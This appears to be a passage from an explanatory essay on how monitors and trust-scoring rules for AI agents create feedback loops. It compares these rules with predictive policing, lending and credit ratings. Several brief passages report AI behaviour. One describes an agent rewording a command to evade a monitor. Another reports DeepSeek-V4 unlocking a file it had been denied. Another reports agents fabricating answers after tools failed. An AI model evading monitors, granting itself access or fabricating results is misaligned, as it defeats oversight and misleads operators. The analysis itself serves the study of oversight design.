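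Human attention is harder to expand. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covers more than 99.9% of their traffic but sends people only the interactions that look problematic. Staff can then correct false alarms, but they have little chance of finding what the monitor missed. Some designs for automated review also have a fixed budget. *BRA-Audit* (2026), a system for teams of agents, checks a set share of the candidate steps in each round. It chooses them using a graph of how the agents' outputs depend on one another, which need not favour agents with old flags. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) gives its auditor a budget for each review cycle and uses the results to promote or demote agents. It partly randomises the audits so that agents cannot predict them, which should also make the auditor less likely to keep returning to the same agent.

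A second assumption is that unreviewed actions produce no flags. This is true of false alarms, but not always of real damage. If an agent deletes the wrong database, engineers will probably notice and report it even if no one was reviewing the agent, much as a resident might call the police about a crime no officer saw. Such reports soften the feedback loop, but two harmless agents generate none, so the reports have no effect when every flag is false.

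The model also assumes that the officer looks equally hard in both areas. If an agent's record sways its reviewers, two agents that behave identically will have different flag rates, and the loop will move from the random split towards one agent getting every check.

In the urn model, visits also don't change the crime rate, although real patrols can deter crime. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found that police presence directed by an algorithm reduced serious property crime. Similarly, reviewing an agent could lead its developers to fix a faulty instruction, and the agent would then collect fewer flags. This corrects the loop only when there is a fault to fix, so it doesn't help a harmless agent whose record is due to bad luck.

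Concentrating checks is sometimes the right choice. Ensign and colleagues wanted each area's share of the police to match its share of the crime, but an operator might instead want to catch as many harmful actions as possible. If every check of the worst agent is equally productive, checking only that agent catches the most. With crime rates of 10% and 11% in two areas, visiting only the second finds 11 crimes per 100 visits, while dividing visits in proportion to crime finds about 10.5. The gain is small, and nobody would notice if the first area became worse. When the flags are false alarms, concentrating the checks catches no additional harmful actions.

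### Correcting for where reviewers looked

The mistake in the urn is to treat the number of crimes found in an area as a measure of crime, when it also depends on the number of visits. If x is the share of visits that go to A, the chance of adding a red ball on a given day is xλ_A, and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − x)λ_B. Ensign and colleagues correct this by sometimes discarding a discovery. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if its colour differs from the first. The chances become

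- for a red ball, x × λ_A × (1 − x)
- for a black ball, (1 − x) × λ_B × x

An officer who goes to A on 90% of days would discard 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. The rates at which new balls are added for A and B both contain the factor x(1 − x), so their ratio is λ_A to λ_B, whatever the urn holds. The proportions in the urn therefore converge on the true ratio of crime rates.

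The alternative is to keep every discovery and weight it by the inverse of the probability of the visit. If the officer visits an area with probability p and finds crime at a rate λ, the expected addition is p × λ × 1/p = λ. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, introduced in 1952 to correct for surveys that sampled some groups more often than others.

Both methods work on the two identical agents. On an average day, the monitor checks the first agent 750 times and raises three false alarms, and checks the second 250 times and raises one.

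| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checks | 75% | 25% |
| False alarms found | 3 | 1 |
| Average number kept after discarding | 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 | 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 |
| Weighted total | 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4 | 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 |

Discarding keeps only 37.5% of the flags in this example, and would keep 18% if the checks were split 90 to 10. Weighting keeps every flag but can produce erratic scores. Suppose an agent gets 1% of 10,000 checks, and the monitor would have raised about 40 false alarms if the agent had received all of them. With 100 checks, the monitor raises no false alarms about two thirds of the time. Otherwise it raises at least one, and each one counts as 100 flags. Neither method can correct for an agent that has no chance of being checked, which is one reason to reserve some checks for random audits.

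Agent operators are better placed than police to use these corrections. Software can log every check, including those that find nothing, and how likely it was to choose that agent. Police forces rarely have such a complete record of where officers looked.

Reports from outside the review process do not depend on where the officer went, so Ensign and colleagues apply the discard rule only to discoveries and count reports from the unvisited area at full weight. They tested the rule on PredPol's algorithm by filtering its input data without altering the software. Its forecasts then fluctuated around the correct share, although they remained noisy.

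The correction recovers the rate at which reviewers find things, which may differ from the rate of real harm. Suppose two agents are harmless, but the monitor wrongly flags 1% of one agent's actions and 0.4% of the other's. A corrected system eventually gives the first agent 71% of the checks. This is much better than nearly all of them, but two harmless agents should not be treated so differently. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution similarly assumes that discovered and reported crimes track true crime rates, and that it may fail if they do not.

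### Evidence from Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, starting in January 2019, using the city's real crime records. They compared PredPol's method with two simpler ones that send officers where recorded crime is densest, one using the past month of records and the other at least a year. They ran each method in eight settings, varying the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all types or only aggravated assault) and whether residents reported 40% of crimes or none. An officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, and detected crimes fed into the next day's forecast.

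Inequality in policing between neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings with PredPol's method, in six with the one-month method and in three with the longer record. But PredPol's method was the most accurate on average in seven settings, and usually had the smallest racial gap over the 300 days. Its bias often started lower but grew faster, so a longer simulation might have reversed the ranking.

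PredPol's method shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults and, in most settings, towards White neighbourhoods when it used all crimes. The bias also grew unevenly, sometimes subsiding and then resuming as the pattern of reported crime changed. The urn model, in which attention moves steadily towards one area, is therefore too simple to describe a city, but its basic prediction that attention tends to concentrate held in most settings.

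Like the Oakland study, this one cannot show how much crime the police actually missed. Semsar and colleagues treated recorded crimes as all the crimes that occurred, used the same reporting rate everywhere and assumed that patrols do not deter crime.

### Chicago's list of people at risk

Chicago provides evidence from actual policing, and the case is closer to an agent's standing because the police scored people instead of places. In 2013 the city's police department compiled a list of people it considered at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The score counted a person's links to homicide victims through arrests. A person was linked to a victim if they had been arrested with the future victim, or with someone else who had been. Lum and Isaac describe how a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old man, because of the list and warned him not to commit further crimes.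 McDaniel had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Over the following year, people on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide. Police were about 50% more likely to record a contact with them, and 2.88 times as likely to arrest them for a shooting.

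Saunders and colleagues found no sign that officers' extra contact with these people led to the extra arrests. The police department's explanation was that officers looked through the list for suspects when a shooting happened. If so, the list affected arrests by changing whom officers suspected. An agent's standing could have a similar effect if an engineer investigating a broken server started with the agents that had the worst records.

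The arrests may have been correct. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the list could have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators, but arrest records alone cannot show whether it did. They found no convincing evidence that the programme had provoked more shootings, but could not rule it out. The numbers are also very small, with nine people on the list and five in the matched group arrested for a shooting. People were not put on the list at random, so an unmeasured difference between the groups could have contributed to the gap in arrests.

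The study covers one turn of the loop. It found more arrests after people were listed, but it doesn't show whether those arrests then raised anyone's score. They could have, since being arrested with other people can create new links to them.

### What the Los Angeles trial tested

The main experimental evidence on the other side comes from Los Angeles. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed a trial that three police divisions ran between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target areas, each 500 feet square. A random draw decided whether the map showed areas chosen by PredPol's algorithm or by a police analyst, and the officers did not know which.

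Black, Latino and white people made up similar shares of arrests whether or not the algorithm chose the day's target areas, with no statistically significant difference. Total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower on days when the algorithm chose. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on those days, but the areas also had more reported crime. With the algorithm, the ratio of arrests to crimes was about the same in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

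This is useful evidence that replacing analysts with the algorithm did not noticeably change the racial make-up of arrests. It is weak evidence about whether either method was fair, because the analysts also sent officers where they expected crime. If both methods had inherited the same bias from past records, the comparison would not have revealed it. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether arrests were biased in general. Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

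The trial's forecasts should largely avoid the urn model's runaway result, which depends on crimes that officers discover themselves. They used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which mostly come from victims. The lack of a significant difference is therefore compatible with the urn model. Brantingham and colleagues warn that pessimism may be justified if forecasts use arrests or crimes where officers have more discretion. A monitor's flags are more like those data, since they exist only where the monitor has looked.

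The design was also poorly suited to detecting slow feedback because the algorithm and the analysts alternated in the same divisions, often on consecutive days. If patrols on the algorithm's days had distorted the crime records, the analysts would then have worked from those same records, and the two sets of days could still have looked alike. To measure the loop, researchers would have to give each method its own areas and records for long enough that the records could diverge.

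## What a restricted agent can no longer show

A lender that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Its accounts show when a borrower defaults, but not when the lender turned away someone who would have repaid. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the lender learns the true outcome, or label, only for the people an earlier decision let through. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. Courts face it too, since a judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial cannot learn how that person would have behaved on release.

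Lenders rarely measure the gap, because doing so means lending to people they expect to default. Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, measured it by approving 1,967 applications at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of these loans went bad, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo approved in its usual way. Since Monedo normally accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, these figures imply that roughly 16% to 27% of the people it refused would have repaid. Most refusals were right, but Monedo could not have learned from its ordinary records which ones were wrong, or how many.

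### Blocked actions and missing attempts

The ferry company likewise doesn't learn that the branch deletion its monitor blocked would have done no harm, because the branches stay on the server. If the monitor lets a harmful deletion through, an engineer will probably notice the branch is gone and complain. An operator that adjusts its monitor after each visible accident will therefore tend to make it stricter.

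How much the company can learn depends on how far the action got.

| What happened | What the company can find out afterwards |
|---|---|
| The monitor allowed the action | Whether it did harm, if someone notices |
| The monitor blocked the action | What the agent tried to do, but not what would have followed |
| The agent no longer had the tool | Nothing, because the agent made no attempt |

A blocked action is easier to investigate than a refused loan, because the main question is often whether the user wanted the action, and an engineer can answer that without running it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses a similar substitute for missing outcomes in medicine. Treatment decisions determine which patients have a recovery outcome on record, so for the uncertain cases the evaluation relies on experts' judgements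 of what would have happened. These judgements are imperfect, but using them is better than leaving those patients out.

Removing an agent's tool leaves less evidence than refusing a loan, because a refused borrower has still filled in an application that the lender can keep and study. In Amazon's tiered design, the software removes forbidden tools from a demoted agent's list, so engineers have no failed requests for those tools to review. The agent can build a spotless record of reading files, but that is weak evidence about whether it can safely deploy software.

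Retraining the monitor may not help, because the new data have the same gap. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up as far as possible from the model that complete data would give. Their proof uses an example that can be put in terms of lending. All applicants would repay. One in ten belongs to type A and the rest to type B. The lender's model has one adjustable number, θ, which cannot be negative. It scores type A applicants θ and type B applicants −θ, and the lender accepts anyone who scores zero or more.

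With data on everyone, the best θ is zero, and the lender accepts all applicants. If θ starts slightly above zero, the lender accepts only type A. All of them repay, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum. The lender then refuses 90% of its good customers with the greatest confidence the model allows, and later retraining doesn't correct this because the lender only collects data on type A. The example is contrived, since one number has to score both types and a more flexible model might not err so badly, but it shows that frequent retraining does not by itself prevent this kind of error.

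### A miss rate based on noticed mistakes

Selective labels also affect measurements of a monitor's accuracy. Anthropic's monitor missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, a figure used in several calculations above. Anthropic collected those actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes any that nobody noticed. Anthropic says the set is small because each case requires the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it.

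Doctors call the corresponding problem verification bias. If only patients who already look ill get the definitive test, the measured accuracy of a quick first test will be misleading, because nobody knows how many sick patients the quick test missed among the rest.

The direction of the error depends on whether people and the monitor overlook the same things. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers allows a check because the testers and the monitor judged the same planted commands. From the published counts, testers stopped about 143 commands, and the monitor missed 6 of them (4%). Testers approved roughly 910, and the monitor missed 110 of those (12%). The monitor's true miss rate over all the commands was 11%, but a test set of only the commands that testers stopped would have given 4%.

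The set of 52 also includes actions flagged later, so it is less lopsided than that, and the testers' commands were artificial. The comparison still suggests that 17% is more likely too low than too high.

While designing the monitor, Anthropic also used the 52 cases to tune the fast first stage and to compare versions that read more or less of the session. A design chosen for its results on a test set tends to do worse on new cases, so an operator should not treat 17% as the share of all overeager actions that get past the monitor. The figure is still useful, and Anthropic could have published only the more flattering 5.7% from artificial data thefts.

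### How a refusal becomes permanent

A gap in the data that keeps a whole group out can lead to lock-in. In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) say that a system censors a kind of case if, without outside intervention, it refuses every such case for as long as it runs and so never observes an outcome for one. The refusals may be correct, but the system cannot collect the evidence that would show whether they are.

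They describe four ways in which censoring can begin:

- The starting data contain no successes from the group.
- The records for one group contain more errors than the records for others.
- The operator raises the bar for approval, and later models inherit the resulting gap.
- The group's characteristics, or the way the system records them, change after training.

Errors in lending records are the closest match to a monitor's false alarms. In one example, 70 of 100 people in a group are good risks, but the records wrongly mark 40% of the good ones as bad, so only 42 appear to be good. A lender that approves any group with a success rate above 50% will refuse everyone in this one, and no new outcomes can then correct the records. If a monitor often wrongly flags deletions, an agent whose job is to delete things could lose its permissions in the same way. A raised approval standard also has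 a counterpart, since an operator might tighten its rules for a week after an incident and then retrain the monitor on that week's data.

Chien and colleagues simulated lenders that retrained their models over 12 rounds. In most of the simulations, the censored group was 15% of the population, and the researchers removed all its good borrowers from the starting data. With no safeguard, lenders approved between 0% and 2.7% of the group's applications across eight settings. Two remedies got some of the group approved. Under random exploration, lenders approved 1% of otherwise refused applicants at random. Under recourse, refused applicants learned what they could change to win approval, and the simulation assumed they all made the change before reapplying.

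| Safeguard | Approvals in the group when changes make repayment likelier | Approvals in the group when changes only improve the score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.4% |
| Random exploration | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Recourse | 41.6% | 28.4% |
| Both | 53.0% | 45.3% |
| Unbiased starting data, for comparison | 58.6% | 65.5% |

Recourse raised approvals faster, but it didn't always help the lender learn more. When the changes improved only the score, the model ranked a good borrower above a bad one 71% of the time with recourse, compared with 70% with no safeguard and 76% with random exploration. In the setting with the most variables, recourse brought the group's approvals to only 8%, compared with 27% for random exploration.

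Recourse also fails when the person cannot make the required change. In one simulation, Chien and colleagues slightly narrowed the range of a characteristic that applicants could alter, and the group remained excluded.

For a coding agent, recourse might be a refusal message that tells it to get the user's confirmation first. Getting confirmation makes the action safer and more likely to be approved, whereas rewording the command until the monitor no longer recognises it improves only the verdict. An agent that must complete a series of successful deployments to regain its deployment tool has no recourse, because it cannot deploy anything without that tool.

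Random exploration doesn't get stuck in this way, but it can be slow. If an operator tries one refused case per round, and 1% of refused cases belong to the censored group, it will take 100 rounds on average to see the first. That single success is unlikely to change the model. A bad trial also harms the people or systems it affects. For example, a lender's customer could default, or one of the ferry company's servers could be damaged.

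### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders have a cheaper alternative called reject inference. Kiefer and Larson (2004) describe it as a family of methods that use refused applicants' characteristics to help build a scoring model, although nobody knows how their loans would have performed. In the simplest version, the lender scores the refused applicants with its current model, labels the riskier ones as defaulters and the rest as good, and retrains with them added to the data. The danger is that the current model's mistakes become training data.

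Kozodoi and colleagues designed a more cautious version:

1. Drop the refused applicants who are least like the accepted ones, since the model knows little about them, and those who are most like them, since they add little.
2. Label the rest with a simple model, and keep only the labels it is most confident about.
3. Train a more powerful model on the accepted applicants and the newly labelled ones.
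4. Repeat until the estimated performance stops improving.

They tested this method and eight others on the 1,967 randomly approved loans. Three of the paper's authors worked for Monedo at the time.

| Treatment of refused applicants | How often the model ranked a bad loan as riskier than a good one | Bad loans among those it would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 79.8% | 23.9% |
| Mark all of them as defaulters | 66.8% | 31.4% |
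| Give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble them | 80.4% | 23.5% |
| Add cautious guesses, as above | 81.7% | 22.1% |

Kozodoi and colleagues call reject inference a hard problem with modest potential. Only four of the nine methods had a better average rank than ignoring the refused applicants, and the best method gained about two percentage points.

Marking every refused applicant as a defaulter was the worst choice, even though most of them would have defaulted. An operator does the same thing if it retrains a monitor with every blocked action labelled harmful. In the worked example at the start, only 14% of flags were correct, so 86% of those labels would be wrong.

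Guessing refused applicants' outcomes helped more with testing a model than with training one. When the researchers tested Monedo's model on accepted loans alone, their estimate of its ranking accuracy was typically off by 12 percentage points. The typical error fell to about one point when they included refused applicants, drawing each one's outcome at random with a probability taken from an existing score and averaging over many draws. They calculated that better testing was worth about $29 on an average loan of $375, compared with about $3 for better training. Even poor guesses about refused applicants were better than leaving them out. For an agent operator, this suggests estimating how often blocked actions were acceptable before trusting a monitor's measured accuracy.

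All these methods depend on an assumption that a lender cannot test with its own records, because those records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. The usual assumption is that accepted and refused applicants with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to repay. This holds if the lender used only those characteristics to decide, but not if a loan officer refused people after learning something that was not recorded.

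Agent operators are in a slightly better position. If software makes every decision and logs everything it used, the assumption holds by design. It fails once engineers override the monitor for reasons they don't record. A complete log also doesn't help where the monitor blocked every action of some kind, because there are no outcomes to learn from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail under selective labels even when nothing relevant is hidden. They suggest using consistent expert decisions as evidence about some of the missing outcomes. This requires experts who look carefully. People who approve nearly all of an agent's permission requests are consistent, but their decisions may not be informative.

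### Thin records

A restricted agent's record is also shorter, which makes any score based on it less reliable. The same problem arises in credit scoring, where lenders call a short credit history a thin file. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied the credit records of 50 million people in the United States and found that scores predicted default less accurately for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. To get around selective labels, they checked whether unsuccessful mortgage applicants defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

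In a model of mortgage lending, the standard deviation of random error in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. Training a separate model for each group hardly narrowed the gap, but differences in the credit files, such as their length and variety, explained about half of it.

Noise alone can keep a good applicant out. A sensible lender trusts an unreliable score less and moves its estimate towards the average:

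estimate = average + w × (score − average), where w = V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of true quality and E is the variance of the error in the score. Suppose that agents' true quality averages 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and a company gives deployment rights to agents whose estimated quality is at least 65. Two agents both score 70. The first has a long record and a standard error of 5 points, so the weight w on its score is 0.8 and its estimate is 68. The second has a short record and a standard error of 11 points, so w is 0.45, its estimate is 64.5, and the company refuses it deployment rights.

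The rule is reasonable given what the company knows, but it can favour agents with short records. A poor agent with a short record looks closer to average than it is, which helps it pass when the bar is below average. Short records cause the most trouble for good agents seeking permissions with a high bar.

Many companies would skip this adjustment and divide flags by actions. Suppose two harmless agents both have a true false-alarm rate of 0.4%, but one has had 5,000 actions checked and the other only 50. The first will usually have between 12 and 29 flags, so its measured rate will be fairly close to 0.4%. The second has an 18% chance of at least one flag, and a single flag makes its measured rate 2%, five times too high.

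Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would cut the difference in mortgage approval rates by up to half. They also point out that unequal access to credit now produces unequal credit files later, which they call "credit score hysteresis" (a broader sense of the word than in Amazon's tier rules). An agent confined to low-risk work can get stuck in the same way, because its record on riskier work stays thin no matter how long it behaves well.

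### Downgrades that bring on the failure they predict

A restriction can change an outcome as well as hide it. A credit downgrade, for example, can weaken a company, because companies often face higher interest or other demands from lenders when their rating falls. In a 2002 survey by the rating agency Moody's, 87.5% of firms reported contracts with clauses triggered by ratings.

*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011; published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2013) models a firm whose income fluctuates at random and whose interest rate rises when its rating falls. The owners keep paying until income drops so low that the firm is no longer worth keeping, and then default. The rating agency is unbiased and wants only to be accurate, so it bases the rating on the probability of default within a fixed period.

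The agency's ratings and the owners' decisions about when to default reinforce each other. Lower ratings raise interest, which makes it worthwhile for the owners to default sooner. That raises the probability of default, so an accurate agency has to lower its ratings further. The process settles when the owners' choice is best given the ratings and the ratings are accurate given that choice.

There may be several such points. At the mildest, ratings are high, the firm pays low interest and it is likely to survive. At the harshest, ratings are low, the firm pays high interest and it defaults early. The ratings are accurate in both cases. In one of Manso's numerical examples, expected bankruptcy losses are about 10% of the firm's asset value at the harshest point and close to zero at the mildest.

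A small shock can also remove the mild outcome, and a highly rated firm may then fall several grades or default at once, which analysts call a credit cliff. Rating agencies have struggled with the circularity. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Standard & Poor's explained why it usually left such clauses out of its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". It later changed its view.

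Manso's model can have several outcomes, but it has only one if the interest rate does not depend on the rating, or under one common model of how income fluctuates.

The agent version is simpler because an agent does not have to decide to give up. Suppose an agent completes 95% of its tasks with all its tools and 70% without some of them, and the company grants the full set only to agents it expects to complete at least 85%. For this same agent, a forecast of 95% comes true because the company grants all the tools, and a forecast of 70% comes true because it withholds some.

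A gradual rule can avoid this. Suppose that permissions shrink smoothly as the forecast falls, so that

success rate = 57 + 0.4 × forecast

Only a forecast of 95% now comes true. If the company wrongly starts at 70%, the agent completes 85% of its tasks. A new forecast of 85% leads to a result of 91%, and a forecast of 91% leads to 93.4%. The error shrinks because each point of error in the forecast changes the result by less than a point. Valdrighi and colleagues describe a general theorem of this kind, which says that if a model has a weak enough effect on the world, repeated retraining on complete data converges to a model that fits the data its own use produces. Sharp tiers make a strong effect more likely, since crossing one boundary can remove several tools at once.

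### Do agents fail more when they lose permissions?

Experiments in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) confirm part of this mechanism. The paper tested a gate that checks each tool call against fixed, formally written rules, using five small language models on simulated customer-service tasks. When the gate refused calls without explanation, the share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 68.9%. When refusals included the broken rule and a hint, the share fell only to 70.9%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

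Removing a whole class of permissions did far more damage. When agents on a second benchmark could read data but not change it, their success rate on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. It stayed at about 75% on the telecommunications tasks, which rarely required changes. The damage therefore depends on whether the task needs the missing permission. The restriction also reduced the success rate of attacks that gave the agent malicious instructions directly, from 57.9% to 5.9%.

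Agents also retry refused calls. In the customer-service tests, when the gate gave no explanation for its refusals, it blocked 983 calls involving 620 different actions. A company that lowered an agent's standing for every blocked call would have counted about 59% more offences than one that counted each action once. When the gate explained its refusals, it blocked 719 calls involving 526 actions. Agents eventually met the missing requirement and carried out 9.1% of the refused actions with explanations, compared with 5.5% without.

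In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke agents' tools in 2,100 runs. Every task had another route to the answer. When the four agents were denied access to a file, they reached the right answer in 6.6% of runs, compared with 58.3% after a network error, which often cleared on a second try. In 78.1% of the denied-file runs, the agent gave no answer or reported that the data were unavailable. In the remaining 15.3%, it gave a false or unsupported answer, which could even protect its standing if nobody checked. When access was denied or a login was missing, agents repeated a failing call at least twice in 22% of runs.

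Agents in the experiment were normally prevented from changing file permissions. When the researchers lifted that ban, DeepSeek-V4's success rate after being refused access rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, because it could unlock the file itself. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, barely improved. The experiment counted unlocking the file as a successful recovery, but a monitor in a real company might well flag an agent that gave itself access to a file it had been denied. A capable agent could therefore be flagged more often because it found ways to finish its work.

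Neither team kept a standing score. The experiments show that refusals can cause failures and retries, but not that these lead to further restrictions, which then cause more failures and retries. The full cycle remains a conjecture for AI agents. Its strength would depend on whether the operator counts failed tasks against the agent, and on whether the agent still sees the tools it can no longer use.

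### Why a self-fulfilling score can look accurate

The usual test of a score is to compare its forecasts with what happened. Suppose a company has 100 identical agents that each complete 95% of tasks with all their tools and 70% without some of them. Early false alarms leave half of the agents with low standing, so the company restricts their tools. It forecasts 70% success for the restricted half and 95% for the other half, and both forecasts match the results exactly.

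The score also seems to distinguish good agents from bad ones, even though the agents were identical. If every agent performs the same number of tasks, the low-standing half accounts for 86% of the failures. In a random pair of one failed and one successful task, the failed one belongs to the agent with lower standing 72% of the time, counting ties as half. A random score would get 50%, and the restrictions account for the whole difference.

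Flags can be just as misleading, because closer checking of agents with low standing makes past flags predict future ones.

Selective labels can also make a decision-maker look more accurate than it is, because the cases that would expose its errors are missing from the test. In the first setting of Chien and colleagues' simulation, the lender that shut out a whole group appeared to rank borrowers correctly 79.5% of the time, judging by the data it had collected, compared with 77.9% for the lender with unbiased starting data. On a fair sample of all applicants, the figures were 67.1% and 77.7%, so anyone choosing between the lenders from their own records would have picked the less accurate one.

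## How an agent regains standing, and when it cannot

How long a false alarm counts against an agent depends on the rule for regaining standing. Suresh and Gao did not measure recovery in AgentCap, the research gate from Virginia Tech, so the AgentCap figures here are calculations from their published rule and default settings.

### Climbing back in AgentCap

An anomaly removes 30% of an agent's trust, so one false alarm takes a new agent from 0.8 to 0.56. Under the sample banking policy, two refused payment requests would then lower its trust to 0.274 and put it in the sandbox.

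If the agent makes no such requests, its trust recovers slowly. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between its trust and the maximum of 1. The agent must have a trust of at least 0.8 to make payments, so the gap has to shrink from 0.44 to 0.20. After n normal outcomes the gap is 0.44 × 0.99ⁿ, so the agent needs 79 normal outcomes to reach that level.

The rule counts outcomes, regardless of how long they take. An agent that makes 200 calls a day could recover in less than half a day, but one that makes five a day would need 16 days. A restricted agent may also have less to do. An agent that only pays bills could do little except check the balance, if the policy still allows that. But 79 balance checks would be enough to recover, because every normal outcome earns the same credit. That helps an innocent agent, but a harmful one could regain the right to send money just as easily.

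One anomaly lowers even a perfect trust score to 0.7, so the agent loses the right to make payments and needs 41 normal outcomes to regain it. An agent can therefore make payments only if its last 41 outcomes were all normal, or if it is new and has had no anomalies.

Suppose an innocent agent keeps working and a share q of its outcomes are false alarms. Its trust settles around the level m at which the average gain from normal outcomes equals the average loss from false alarms:

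(1 − q) × r × (1 − m) = q × d × m

Here r is the recovery rate of 0.01 and d is the penalty of 0.3. Solving for m gives

m = (1 − q)r / ((1 − q)r + qd)

This ignores the thresholds at which the gate starts to refuse requests and lowers trust further. Suresh and Gao give no false-alarm rate for AgentCap, so the table again uses the two rates of Anthropic's monitor, plus 1% as a value between them.

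| False-alarm rate | Long-run average trust | Chance of 79 normal outcomes in a row | Share of the time when payments are barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.89 | 73% | At least 15% |
| 1% | 0.77 | 45% | At least 34% |
| 8.5% | 0.26 | 1 in 1,100 | At least 97% |

If the false-positive rate is above about 0.8%, an innocent agent's average trust is lower than its starting trust. At 8.5%, the average is below 0.3, the level at which the sample policy revokes all permissions, so the agent would be in the sandbox long before its trust settled.

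The sandbox is the clearest case of lock-in. Four normal outcomes would lift an agent's trust from 0.274 back above 0.3, but the gate denies every request from a sandboxed agent. The agent therefore can't have any normal outcomes, and each further request lowers its trust again. Suresh and Gao describe no release from this state. Without one, an innocent agent stays there until an operator steps in. The slow rise of trust is a much smaller problem, since even an agent with zero trust would need only 161 normal outcomes to reach 0.8 if the gate let it act.

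Suresh and Gao's test of 23 settings could not show how much the recovery rate matters, because it measured only how an agent enters the sandbox and what happened to one legitimate request. Those results were the same at every recovery rate they tried, from 0.005 to 0.05. But by the same calculation as before, an agent at 0.56 would need 158 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8 at the slowest rate and 16 at the fastest.

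### Waiting for a clean run

Many recovery rules ask for an unbroken run of good behaviour instead of a gradual rise. Suppose an agent gets its permissions back after k actions in a row without a flag, and the monitor wrongly flags a share q of its actions. To complete a run of k, the agent first has to complete a run of k − 1 and then perform one more action. With probability q the monitor flags that action, and the agent starts again from nothing. If E(k) is the expected number of actions, then

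E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + q × E(k)

and working up from E(0) = 0 gives

E(k) = ((1 − q)⁻ᵏ − 1) / q

| Clean actions required | Expected wait at a 0.4% false-alarm rate | At 1% | At 8.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 actions | 11 | 17 |
| 20 | 21 | 22 | 58 |
| 50 | 55 | 65 | 990 |
| 100 | 123 | 173 | 85,000 |

Under the ordinary monitor, an innocent agent needs only slightly more than 50 actions to complete a run of 50 clean ones. If the operator responds to the original flag by making the monitor stricter, the same requirement takes about 18 times as long. Doubling the requirement to 100 roughly doubles the wait under the ordinary monitor but multiplies it by 86 under the stricter one. An operator who sets the length of the run with the ordinary monitor in mind could easily underestimate the wait under the stricter one.

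The stricter monitor, Anthropic's first filter alone, separates harmful agents from harmless ones a little better than the full check. Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are harmful, and each monitor misses them at the rate Anthropic measured. Under the full check, this agent needs 89 actions on average to complete a run of 50, or 1.6 times as many as an innocent agent. Under the filter alone, it needs about 2,100, or 2.1 times as many. But innocent agents also need over 900 more actions on average under the filter alone than under the full check.

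The formula assumes that false alarms arrive independently, and it can be badly wrong when they don't. Suppose an agent deletes a branch on every 40th action, and a monitor always flags the deletion because it can't see the planning ticket. The false-alarm rate is 2.5%, so the formula gives an expected wait of 102 actions, but the agent will never complete 50 clean actions in a row while it keeps doing its job. Amazon's design, which requires a score above a threshold for a full 50-action window, is more forgiving because a single flag need not bring the score below the threshold.

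### Same condition, different permissions

Rules that make a level harder to regain than to keep (hysteresis) also create path dependence, meaning that two agents in the same condition can hold different permissions because of what happened to them earlier. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) studies one such rule in detail, the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP).

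TRAP first combines three measurements, each between 0 and 1, into a readiness score:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

The score corresponds to one of six levels of authority, from 0 to 5, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. A new agent starts at the level that matches its readiness. At each later interval, TRAP applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last interval, the agent drops at once to the level that matches its new readiness, unless it is already lower.
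2. If readiness is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level, that interval counts towards promotion. After three such intervals in a row, the agent rises one level.
3. Otherwise the level stays the same, and the count towards promotion returns to zero.

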